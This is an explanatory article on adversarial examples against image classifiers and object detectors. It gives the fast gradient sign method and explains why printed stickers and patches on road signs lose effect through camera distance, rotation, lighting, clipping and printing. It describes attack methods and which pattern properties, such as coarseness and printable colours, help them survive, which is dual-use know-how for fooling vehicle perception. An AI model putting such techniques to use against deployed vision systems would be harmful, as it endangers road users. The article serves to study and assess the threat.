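# Why adversarial examples weaken outside controlled conditions

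## Adversarial examples and the path from object to model

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) likens such inputs to optical illusions for machines. In the best-known case, an attacker adds a faint, calculated pattern, called a perturbation, to a photograph of a panda that a model labels correctly. The model then labels the altered photograph a gibbon with high confidence, though a person sees the same panda in both pictures.

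In early papers, an adversarial example was an input with changes too slight to notice. The term now also covers a sticker on a road sign or printed spectacle frames. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, class all of these as evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the training alone and alters only what the finished model receives. They also regard designing a model that resists evasion and stays accurate as an open problem. On a stored image, then, the attacker still has the advantage. But a car's camera films physical objects, from a distance and in whatever light there is, and many perturbations that work on the image file fail on the object.

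### How a digital adversarial example works

A computer stores a colour photograph as a long list of numbers, three per pixel, usually from 0 to 255. A classifier is a model that takes the numbers for an image already cropped around one object and returns one label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong. An attacker uses the same calculus but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering each number slightly would increase the model's error.

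Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the cost. The term ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Nearly every value in the image changes by exactly ε, and none changes by more. The computation takes one backward pass through the network.

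Small changes to an image can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. If the image has n values and the weights have average size m, changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. A 224 by 224 color image has about 150,000 values, so with weights of size 0.01 (an invented figure) and an ε of 0.007, the total moves by about 10.5. If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.03. The perturbation is strong because a huge number of tiny changes push the total in the same direction, so disturbing their arrangement can weaken it.

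The panda's perturbation used an ε of 0.007, about one step on the 8-bit scale. Goodfellow and his co-authors used a much larger ε, a quarter of the range from black to white, on handwritten digits and got a simple classifier to mislabel 99.9 percent of them. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the method to 50,000 photographs and found that even the smallest perturbations halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time.

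The recipe clearly works, but it is less clear why. Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed its success to networks being too linear, that is, too much like the weighted sum above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested that idea by measuring how networks behave between an image and its adversarial version, and found more non-linearity in that direction than in a random one. The weighted sum is best taken as an intuition for how small changes accumulate.

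Kurakin and colleagues also repeated the step many times, each time recomputing the gradient and moving each pixel by one level, while keeping the total change within ε. This produces finer perturbations, which fool the model more often and damage the picture less. An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label and changes the pixels in the direction that makes it more likely.

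### What a physical attacker controls

All of this assumes that the attacker can feed the finished file directly to the model. According to Kurakin and colleagues, every earlier study of adversarial examples for neural networks had made that assumption. Such a digital attacker controls every pixel, including the background, and sets the exact values the model receives.

A physical attacker controls only the surface of one object. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which tested stickers on road signs, describes the resulting constraints. The camera's distance and angle change continuously as a car approaches, and the light and weather also vary. The perturbation has to fit inside the outline of the sign because the attacker can't control the background, which looks different from every viewpoint. A printer can produce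 only certain colours, and it reproduces those with some error.

The camera must also be able to register the change, which limits how faint it can be. Goodfellow and colleagues had motivated their bound ε by imagining a change so small that the sensor or the file format would discard it. A change that small makes a striking demonstration on a computer, but it is a poor starting point for a sticker because the camera may not record it.

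One advantage of a physical attack is that the attacker can print a perturbation and let a camera capture it, which removes the need for direct access to the model's input data (*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, 2025). Someone who can already write pixel values into a car's computer presumably has more direct ways to interfere with it. An attack through the camera would be a new capability for someone who can only put up a printed pattern.

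### The imaging chain, from stop sign to model

The imaging chain is everything between the object and the model's input. The object might be a stop sign to which an attacker has stuck a computed pattern. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of 77 papers on the security and robustness of vehicle cameras, describes the stages of the chain, starting with the scene.

The path starts with the printer, which turns the attacker's file into ink. Light from the sun or a headlamp then falls on the stop sign, and part of it reflects towards the car. Shadows, sunbeams and rain alter how much light reaches the car. The car's position determines how large the sign appears and how much perspective skews it.

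A lens focuses the light onto the sensor, an array of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements cannot distinguish colours, so a mosaic of filters covers them. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green filters. Car cameras often use variants with clear elements, and in one of these only one element in four has a colour filter, which is red. Such a sensor may record two dots of different colours on the sticker as nearly the same.

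Next, a circuit converts the measurements into digital numbers. Many sensors do this line by line, so the camera on a moving car records one edge of the sign a moment before the other. The sensor chip may then correct faulty pixels, crop the image, adjust its tones and remove some noise. Many automotive sensors also combine several exposures of the same scene to keep detail in both bright and dark areas.

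The data then travel to an image signal processor. Each element has measured at most one colour, so the processor estimates the missing ones from neighbouring elements, which is called demosaicing. It usually stores each value with fewer bits than the sensor supplied, corrects colour and tone, and removes more noise. It may also shrink or crop the picture to suit the model, or compress it with some loss of detail. The vision model receives its list of numbers only after these steps. Software also uses the finished image to reset the exposure, so a bright sky behind the sign can change how the sign looks in the next frame.

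*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared patterns digitally pasted into an image with the same patterns applied to real objects as stickers. Through a dashboard camera, more than 99 percent of the pixels differed between the two versions. This rules out any attack that depends on exact pixel values, but other attacks might still work, because the count includes pixels that differ by only one brightness step.

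Many of these processing steps also vary from one manufacturer to another. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) demonstrated perturbations tailored to one camera's lens or image processor. They produced the attacker's chosen label in more than 90 percent of cases but left other cameras with the same classifier unaffected. In practice, a physical attack targets a camera and a model together. *AdvScene* (2026) still names viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing flaws and sensor noise as a central challenge, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) addresses the problem for cameras that view vehicles from the air.

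### Patches, detectors and unknown models

Published success rates differ enormously, partly because the attacks use different kinds of perturbation. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel a little. An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern that causes the error by changing a few pixels in one area as much as the attacker likes. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presented patches that an attacker can place anywhere in a classifier's view, without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in the scene. The classifier then ignores those objects and reports the label that the attacker chose. People can see such a patch, but its pattern is also strong enough for a camera to record. On road signs, attackers use either stickers on the real sign or a poster that covers or imitates the whole sign.

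The kind of model matters just as much. A classifier receives an image already cropped around the sign, while a detector must find the objects in a whole scene as well as label them. Some detectors, such as the YOLO family, do this in one stage; others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then label them. Both types evaluate many candidate boxes at different positions and scales, so an attack that hides the sign in one box may fail to hide it in another. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) reports that detectors are widely believed to be much harder to fool for this reason, and Vassilev and colleagues agree that they are harder to attack. A successful attack on a classifier therefore does not show that a car would have missed the sign.

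Then there is the question of what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including the weights that the gradient calculation needs. In a black-box transfer attack the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then tries it on an unknown one, which sometimes works because separately trained models tend to share errors. (Other black-box attacks send the target thousands of trial images and learn from its answers, an approach better suited to an online service than to a parked car.)

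Researchers disagree about which threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do, suits vehicles. Eykholt and colleagues defended white-box tests partly by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a car's model through reverse engineering. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found no general method for doing this to commercial sign-recognition systems, and treated transfer as the realistic threat model. Their view is more convincing for cars on sale, though white-box results are still useful for estimating the worst case.

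Attacks on detectors also differ in aim. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) presented methods for two kinds, and *NaturalAE* (2020) credits the same research with proposing the distinction. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, so a car might drive past a stop sign. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there, so a car might brake on an open road. A hiding attack cannot work on a classifier that must always return a label, because the attacker can only change the label, for instance from a stop sign to a speed limit.

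Finally, many studies report frame-level success, the share of single images in which an attack works. Drivers and passengers are affected by system-level success, which is whether the attack changes what the whole product shows or does. The two can differ widely because a car films the same sign many times as it passes.

### Two claims about the threat

People who doubt that adversarial examples endanger cars tend to rely on two claims. The first is that physical conditions, even a small rotation or a change of light, spoil a perturbation that worked on the stored image. The second, which Nick Frosst made as a researcher at Google Brain, is that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign could more easily remove the sign.

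These two arguments are independent. Testing whether a perturbation survives the imaging chain requires measurements with printers, cameras and cars. Whether removing the sign is easier depends on the attacker's aims, tools and chance of getting caught. Using a spanner to remove the sign might still be simpler even if stickers worked in every weather. If stickers failed every time, removing a sign might still be slow, conspicuous or useless to an attacker who wanted the car to detect something that was not there.

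## Why rotation, light and distance weaken a perturbation

A perturbation combines thousands of small changes, each matched to one position in the image. The imaging chain shifts, blends and recolours those changes before they reach the model. It does the same to the underlying picture, but a classifier usually still recognises a stop sign that is slightly tilted or blurred, so the perturbation must be more fragile than the sign.

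In an example with invented numbers, a linear classifier scores grey images of 100 by 100 pixels by taking a weighted sum of the pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1. Each of its 10,000 weights is either +0.02 or −0.02. A positive score means "stop sign", and a clean photograph of one scores +3. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, about five steps on the 8-bit scale, in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so together they lower it by 4, to −1, and the classifier no longer labels the image a stop sign.

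Because this classifier only multiplies and adds, the score of the altered image is the clean score plus the effect of the perturbation, even after the image is shifted, turned or blurred. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, split the score in the same way to explain why cropping an image can undo an attack. They argued that networks learn from photographs of objects in many positions and sizes, so moving the object hardly changes the clean part, but that networks never learned to respond to a perturbation in the same way after it moves. For now, assume that the clean score stays at +3. The correct label then returns once the perturbation loses more than a quarter of its effect.

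### Half a pixel to the right

If the camera moves slightly and the image lands half a pixel further to the right, each new pixel is the average of two old neighbours. Recomputing pixel values like this is called resampling, and it happens whenever an image turns, shifts or changes size.

Write s for the sign of each weight, +1 or −1. The attacker's change at every pixel has the opposite sign, so after the shift the perturbation's effect is

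$$-0.0004\sum_i s_i\,\frac{s_i+s_{i+1}}{2} \;=\; -4\times\frac{1+r}{2}$$

where r is the average product of neighbouring signs. It equals 1 if neighbours always match, −1 if they always differ, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

If the weights vary independently from pixel to pixel, r is about 0 and the effect halves to −2, so the score rises to +1 and the classifier again outputs "stop sign". Half of each new pixel still comes from the value the attacker chose for that position. The other half comes from a neighbour and is as likely to help the attack as to hurt it.

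If the weights are instead constant over square blocks 20 pixels wide, nineteen out of twenty neighbouring pairs lie inside one block and match. The twentieth pair straddles a boundary and may or may not match, so r is about 0.95. After a half-pixel shift, about 97.5 percent of the effect remains, the score is −0.9, and the attack still works. A checkerboard that alternates at every pixel has an r of −1, and the same shift removes its effect completely.

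### Rotation and distance

Rotating an image moves each pixel by its distance from the centre multiplied by the angle in radians. Two degrees is about 0.035 radians, so a pixel 50 pixels from the centre moves by about 1.7 pixels. Roughly three quarters of the image's pixels are more than about 29 pixels from the centre, so they move by more than one pixel.

In a fine pattern, a change that moves by more than a pixel is usually multiplied by an unrelated weight, so on average it contributes almost nothing. Only changes near the middle of the image keep much of their effect. The table gives the classifier's score after several small movements, assuming the software blends the nearest pixels in proportion to their closeness.

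| Change to the image | Score, weights vary by pixel | Score, weights in 20-pixel blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Shift of half a pixel | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Shift of one pixel | +3.0 | −0.8 |
| Turn of 2 degrees | +2.7 | −0.7 |
| Half the resolution | +2.0 | −1.0 |

The last row represents distance. As the camera moves away, each of its pixels covers a larger area of the sign and records the average colour of that area. If one pixel spans 1 centimetre of the sign at 10 metres, it spans 4 centimetres at 40 metres. A sticker 16 centimetres wide shrinks from 16 pixels to 4 but still appears as a distinct patch of colour. At that distance, stripes 1 centimetre wide blur into an even grey.

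Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a formula for this limit. They count how many cells of a printed pattern fall within the width of one camera pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

The number of pattern cells across one pixel is ρ = Rg/s, where R is the number of cells along one side of the pattern, s is the length of that side in metres, and g is the distance in metres that one pixel covers. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a decal for the roof of a vehicle filmed from the air. It has 256 cells along a 2-metre side, and each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so ρ is about 7 and each pixel averages about 51 cells. If the cells vary independently, these averages vary only about a seventh as much as the cells do. Shrestha and colleagues treat texture finer than two cells per pixel as lost, and blur the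 pattern accordingly while they compute it.

Experiments on printed signs fit this account. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that an existing attack on road signs produced very pixelated perturbations, which became less effective as the viewer moved away. Smoother ones worked from farther away. Resizing a frame to fit the model also removes detail, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* points out, so a pattern can lose detail twice before it reaches the model.

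In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) used a smoothing filter to remove detail from a picture of an indoor scene containing an adversarial patch. Under heavy smoothing, a detector did equally well with and without the patch. The patch impaired detection only when enough detail remained. Reducing the number of colours in the picture left the patch about as effective as before, so for this patch at least, spatial detail mattered more than the exact range of colours.

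### Dimming, clipping and noise

Dimming differs from blurring because it scales every pixel value equally. Halving the light halves the clean score to +1.5 and the perturbation's effect to −2, so the total is −0.5 and the label is still wrong. Uniform dimming can't restore the correct label in this model because it shrinks the score without changing its sign. Real networks also add constants that don't shrink with the light, so they may not follow this rule exactly. In near-darkness, the score would be so close to zero that sensor noise could make it positive or negative.

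Too much light can also erase the pattern through clipping, in which the camera records any value above its maximum of 1 as 1. Suppose the attacker raised one pixel from 0.90 to 0.92, and the exposure is a fifth too long. The pixel would exceed 1 with or without the attacker's change, so the camera records 1 either way. Clipping also happens at the dark end of the scale, and it erases coarse patterns as readily as fine ones. In the example, clipping would restore the label once it erased the pattern on more than a quarter of the pixels, provided the clean score did not drop.

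Schack and colleagues found the same contrast with a printed patch, which kept working in dim light but failed once the image began to clip. They had fixed the camera's exposure so that clipping would occur. A car camera that adjusts its exposure and combines several exposures of each scene should clip less often, though low sun on a white sticker could presumably still cause clipping. The effect of coloured light is harder to predict, because a blue lamp dims the three colour channels by different amounts and can change the balance between the sign and the perturbation.

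Sensor noise seems likely to disrupt a faint pattern. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, three cameras photographed a motionless laboratory scene every 30 seconds, and on average 78 percent of the pixels changed between consecutive pictures. The paper gives this as a reason why digital patches fail when printed, but it did not measure how much of the failure the noise caused.

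The example suggests that noise should matter less than the count implies. If each pixel varies at random by about 0.02, as much as the attacker changed it, the variations mostly cancel and the total moves by only about 0.04. The noise would have to be about 25 times stronger to typically move the total by 1, the amount needed to bring the score back to zero. A deliberate correction can do this by moving each pixel only 0.005 in the right direction. Resampling is effective because, like a deliberate correction, it always subtracts from the attack, since it replaces part of the pattern with something unrelated to the weights.

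Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a general version of this. Imagine a point at distance ε from a flat boundary between two labels, in a space with n dimensions, one for each pixel value. Add noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ. The chance of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

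In the 10,000-pixel example, the perturbation has length 2, and the attacked image lies 0.5 from the boundary. Noise drawn from a ball of radius 10, five times the perturbation's length, would restore the label less than twice in a million tries.

Sutton and colleagues tested the opposite direction, whether perturbations turn correct labels into wrong ones. On German traffic signs, a small adversarial perturbation could cause an error in about 77 percent of test images. For about 95 percent of those images, none of 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as large caused an error. From the geometry, Sutton and colleagues infer that noise is also unlikely to repair an attacked image, and that natural changes such as a new viewpoint must affect images differently from noise.

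However, Kurakin and colleagues found that noise undid some of their adversarial photographs, and more of them than changes in brightness did. This is consistent with the bound if an image has only just crossed the decision boundary. With a score of −0.02 instead of −1, noise of 0.02 per pixel would restore the correct label in about three cases out of ten. How well a perturbation withstands noise therefore depends on how far past the boundary the attacker pushed the image.

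### Ink, boxes and backgrounds

Unlike dimming, which affects both the sign and the sticker, printing affects only the sticker. If the attacker sticks a printed pattern on a real sign and the ink reproduces only 70 percent of the intended contrast, the sign still contributes +3 but the pattern contributes only −2.8, so the label is correct again. Printers lose contrast this way when a pattern calls for colours more saturated than their inks can produce.

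An attacker who knows the printer can avoid some of this loss. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find which colours one printer could produce. They then computed decals using only those colours and tested them on simulated aerial images. The printable decals did better than decals made from an evenly spaced set of digital colours against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel, and worse against two of four detectors. So a printer's limited colour range does not necessarily weaken an attack designed around it.

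Shrestha and colleagues tested eleven more decals and found that sets of colours matched for number, lightness and saturation still gave quite different results when their hues differed. They therefore rejected the obvious explanation, that printable colours are duller and produce coarser patterns. Coarseness explains why a pattern survives blurring, but it evidently does not determine which colours will fool a given model.

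Detectors also shift the pattern, because the boxes they draw around objects are rarely exact. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) point out in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the pattern appears at a different place and size within the box each time. Researchers commonly count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size can therefore be off by a third of its width and still count as correct. On a 100-pixel image that is 33 pixels, enough to ruin even the pattern of 20-pixel blocks.

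Most boxes are better than that. Lu and colleagues conjectured that detectors resisted adversarial signs because the box moved, but they didn't measure this effect separately. Some detectors also use pixels outside the box when they choose a label, so the sign's exact place in the box matters less. Still, a detector processes many slightly different boxes over a video, and a pattern that works in one may fail in the next.

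An attacker who can change the sign but not the background loses part of the perturbation. If only half of the 10,000 pixels lie on the sign, the effect is −2 and the attack fails. To make up the loss, the attacker has to change each remaining pixel twice as much. Luo and colleagues found a smaller loss in real networks. When they kept only the part of a perturbation that lay on the object, it reduced accuracy nearly as much as the whole perturbation did. The part on the background had far less effect, leaving accuracy about 40 percentage points higher.

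The background also changes the clean score. A sign that scores +3 in front of the sky may score more or less in front of trees, and the attacker cannot choose which. If the new background adds 1.5, an attack that had brought the total down to −1 now leaves it at +0.5 and fails. If it subtracts 1.5, a weaker attack would have been enough.

### Where real networks depart from the example

Luo and colleagues measured most directly how much a small movement weakens a perturbation in a real network. They computed nearly the smallest perturbations that would fool three image classifiers on photographs cropped around an object. The perturbations reduced top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct label was among the classifier's top five, from 82–91 percent to 2–3 percent. When they moved the crop so that about 12 percent of it was background, accuracy recovered to 77–83 percent.

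Those perturbations were barely strong enough to fool the network, so a slight loss could have undone them, and the recovery alone does not show how much of their effect the move destroyed. Luo and colleagues also found that after such a crop, a perturbation had to be about five to eight times larger to fool the network again. In a linear model, that would mean the crop had removed at least four fifths of the effect.

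Their measurements also support the assumption about the clean score, which changed less than the perturbation's effect did. But a change of viewpoint can also lower the clean score enough to help an attacker. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes work by Engstrom and colleagues, who searched among turns of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels and found some that made classifiers mislabel ordinary images. If the half-pixel shift had also cut the clean score from +3 to +1.5, the remaining effect of −2 would have kept the label wrong.

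The simple sum also fails for large changes. Luo and colleagues found that networks behaved linearly only close to the original image, and only in the regions that contained a recognised object. As a perturbation grew, its effect stopped growing in proportion to its size. A printed patch drastically changes the pixels it covers and hides part of the object, so the example describes faint perturbations better than patches.

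In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), perturbations computed to withstand random noise also held up better under rotation, blur and image compression. The linear example does not fully explain this result, because in that example resistance to either noise or blur gives no special protection against the other. Perhaps the method pushed images further past the boundary or produced smoother patterns, either of which would help against both noise and blur.

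Lu and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the fragility of adversarial examples. They saw no reason to expect one pattern to work across two viewing angles and a range of distances. Classifiers are accurate on ordinary images, so they reasoned that adversarial inputs must be rare, and such a pattern would need a connected set of these rare inputs next to the original image. The linear example shows how such a set can arise. Everything on the far side of a flat boundary gets the wrong label, and a coarse pattern keeps the image on that side through a range of small turns and shifts. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks have enough coarse weaknesses of this kind.

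Coarse patterns, however, need larger changes to fool the classifier. Suppose the classifier's weights vary from pixel to pixel, but the attacker prints only 20-pixel blocks so that the pattern will survive the camera. Most of the weights within each block cancel, so a pattern with changes of 0.02 lowers the score by only about 0.16 instead of 4. To flip the label, the attacker would have to change every block by about 0.38, more than a third of the range from black to white, which anyone looking at the sign would see.

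## Laboratory measurements of printed images and patches

In 2016 it was still unclear whether a faint perturbation could survive being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with ordinary office equipment. They printed clean and adversarial photographs side by side, photographed the sheets with a mobile phone and cropped out each picture. They then ran the cropped pictures through Inception v3, the classifier they had used to compute the perturbations. They did nothing to help the perturbations survive, so they regarded their results as a lower bound on what a more careful attacker could achieve.

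The researchers held the phone by hand in normal indoor light and pointed it roughly straight at the page. Each sheet had a QR code in every corner. Software found the four codes and warped the photograph to put them in their known positions, which made every picture square, upright and the same size as the original file. The test therefore included the effects of ink, light, lens and resampling, but the warping removed most of the shift, rotation and change of scale, a correction that a car's camera can't make in the same way because road signs have no such markers around them.

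### The destruction rate

To measure the loss, Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after some change T:

$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(X^k,y^k)\;\overline{C(X^k_{adv},y^k)}\;C(T(X^k_{adv}),y^k)}{\sum_k C(X^k,y^k)\;\overline{C(X^k_{adv},y^k)}}$$

Xᵏ is a clean image, Xᵏ_adv is its adversarial version, and yᵏ is the correct label. C is 1 if the classifier gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, and a bar over C swaps the two values. The denominator counts the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The numerator counts those that regain the correct label after T, which in this experiment means printing, photographing and cropping. If an attack fools the classifier on 60 images and 15 of them regain the correct label after T, d is 25 percent.

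Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks. The fast method takes a single gradient-sign step. The basic iterative method takes many small steps, and the least-likely-class method takes small steps towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability. They tried each attack on 102 randomly chosen images, and again on 102 images chosen because the digital attack succeeded and left the classifier at least 80 percent confident. The table gives the destruction rates in percent, with the limit ε on a scale from 0 to 255.

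| Attack and images | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, random | 12.5 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 61.1 |
| Fast, selected | 5.1 | 14.6 | 32.4 | 49.5 |
| Basic iterative, random | 40.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 71.7 |
| Basic iterative, selected | 60.0 | 64.7 | 77.5 | 80.8 |
| Least-likely class, random | 72.2 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |
| Least-likely class, selected | 87.5 | 88.9 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

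The least-likely-class method was the most effective attack on the stored image files but the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. At ε = 16, it cut the classifier's accuracy on randomly chosen images to 1 percent for the files, but only to 60 percent for the photographs. The fast method cut accuracy to 36 percent for both. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtler perturbations that iterative methods such as least-likely-class find, which the camera destroys more easily.

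Selecting the most successful images helped the fast method but made both iterative methods more fragile. For the iterative methods, confidence on the stored file was therefore a poor guide to whether an attack would still work after printing and photographing. This result fits poorly with the idea that pushing an image further past the decision boundary makes an attack more robust. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods reach very high confidence by adjusting pixels to one another so precisely that photographing the image destroys the effect.

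The destruction rate leaves out errors that the camera introduces. With the fast method at ε = 16, printing and photographing undid one successful attack in eight, but accuracy on the adversarial images barely changed. The process must therefore have caused about as many new errors as it corrected. It also lowered accuracy on the clean images from 85 to 80 percent. For the faintest perturbations, most of the errors in the photographs had little to do with the attack. With the fast method at ε = 2, accuracy was 55 percent on photographs of the adversarial images and 66 percent on photographs of the clean ones.

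To find out which part of the process undid the attacks, Kurakin and colleagues applied artificial changes to adversarial versions of 1,000 stored images, with ε set to 16. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5 percent of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20 percent of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80 or 90 percent for the iterative methods, but no change undid every attack. The low rates for brightness and the high rates for blur match the linear example.

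The experiment did not test the effect of distance. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) later applied the same measure to photographs taken from different distances and reported that changing the distance severely disrupted most attacks.

### A patch in a fixed indoor scene

Schack and colleagues varied angle, size and light one at a time, using patches instead of faint perturbations. Their scene held a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. A webcam filmed it under a lamp with adjustable colour and brightness. They printed two kinds of patch on plain paper. A global patch, computed for the detector YOLOv3, is meant to suppress detections from anywhere in the scene. A local patch, computed for YOLOv5, has to overlap the object it is meant to hide.

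They scored the global patch by its effect on mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how many of the objects a detector finds and how many of its reports are correct. mAP runs from 0 to 1, and a stronger attack lowers it more. They scored the local patches by the detector's confidence in the target object, which also runs from 0 to 1.

The global patch still worked when it was tilted up to about 40 degrees out of the image plane, like a door swinging open, but it stopped working when it was turned more than about 20 degrees within the plane, like a wheel. Geometry may explain part of the difference. A 40-degree tilt narrows the patch and moves its edge by about 12 percent of the patch's width, while a 20-degree turn moves the edge by about 17 percent and also changes the direction of every line in the pattern. A digital version had similar limits, although its effect was stronger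 throughout.

These results contradict the common claim that any small rotation destroys an adversarial image. They do not show that an adversarial image can tolerate rotation without being designed for it, because the method that produced the patch rotated it at random during the computation. The patch also took up a quarter of the picture's width. A faint perturbation not designed for rotation could still fail after a turn of one or two degrees, but Kurakin and colleagues could not test this because of the QR codes in their experiment.

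The limits of the local patches, including the angles at which they worked, depended on the object. Without a patch, YOLOv5 detected the bottle with a confidence of 0.67. A patch 7 centimetres wide reduced this to zero, and it stayed at zero when the researchers turned the patch 60 degrees in either direction within the plane. The tennis racket needed a patch 11 centimetres wide, which lowered its confidence from 0.92 to 0.13. Tilting that patch 30 degrees one way raised the confidence to 0.77, and tilting it 30 degrees the other way raised it to 0.60.

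Patch size mattered at least as much as angle. On the bottle, confidence was 0.55 with a 4-centimetre patch and almost zero with a 7-centimetre patch. Because any large enough piece of paper will hide a bottle, Schack and colleagues repeated the test with patches of random noise and kept a result only if confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the adversarial pattern. The global patch's effect also depended on its position. In digital tests on the tennis racket, the patch stopped working once its edge was about 400 pixels from the edge of the racket's bounding box.

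### Brightness and colour

Light also had a less uniform effect than is commonly claimed. Schack and colleagues varied the illumination from 4 to 61 lux. The global patch still worked in dimmer light but failed when the image clipped, and mAP returned to its value for the scene without a patch. The digital version did not show this failure and performed about equally well at every brightness.

Most of the local patches, by contrast, worked better in brighter light. With a patch on the picture of the person, the detector's confidence was 0.63 at 4 lux, close to the 0.70 it reached in normal light without a patch, but only 0.01 at 61 lux. The patch on the tennis racket behaved more like the global one and weakened in brighter light, with confidence rising from zero at 6 lux to about 0.75 at 45 lux. Schack and colleagues suggest that the local patches improved in bright light because there were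 fewer light spots and less clipping, but they say that the difference needs more tests. Changing the light can therefore weaken a patch, and the direction of the effect varies with the patch and the object.

Coloured light produced the largest gap between physical and digital results. In one comparison, YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 0.40 when a lamp coloured the real scene. When the researchers imitated the lamp digitally by adjusting the hue, brightness, contrast and saturation of a picture taken in ordinary light, mAP was 0.14. The imitation therefore made the attack look much stronger than it was. A small neural network trained on only 23 pictures set the adjustments, so a better imitation may be possible.

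When the light was varied across the full range of colours, the printed global patch failed from sky blue through violet to magenta. The same change of hue made digitally disturbed the patch only slightly, and at different hues. Schack and colleagues conjecture that YOLO's training pictures contain few red and violet scenes.

The measurements by Schack and colleagues also suggest that the lamp changed more than hue. With the local patch on the picture of the person, confidence was 0.60 at a hue setting of 42 degrees and 0.31 at 43 degrees, although the two colours are almost identical. Schack and colleagues note that the lamp also altered brightness. Even in a controlled room, it was hard to change one property of the light without changing others.

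Varying one factor at a time is the best way to find out which factor caused a loss, but it cannot show how losses combine when a car approaches a sign and the size, angle and light all change together. This experiment also used one indoor scene and two public detectors, one of them from 2018. Each patch worked only on the detector the researchers had computed it for.

### The cost of printing alone

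An attack can lose most of its strength when the patch is printed and filmed, even if nobody turns the patch or changes the light. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, researchers computed patches for five objects and two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They first pasted each patch into the image digitally, then printed it on an industrial machine costing about $35,000, stuck it on the object and filmed it with the same camera from half a metre away.

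Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97. Digital patches lowered it to 0.66, but the printed ones lowered it only to 0.90. Printing and filming therefore removed more than three quarters of the effect. The table gives the confidence for each object with YOLOv3.

| Object | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
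| Bottle | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

The cup accounts for most of the printed patches' average effect. The patches had almost no effect on the car, the stop sign and the bottle, and the detector's confidence in the plant was 0.06 higher with a patch than without one. That increase is nearly as large as the average decrease of 0.07 across both detectors, so part of the remaining effect could be ordinary variation between pictures.

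Average confidence also differs from a success rate, because a program usually discards detections below some confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, even the digital patches would have hidden only the cup and the plant from YOLOv3, and the printed patches would have hidden no objects.

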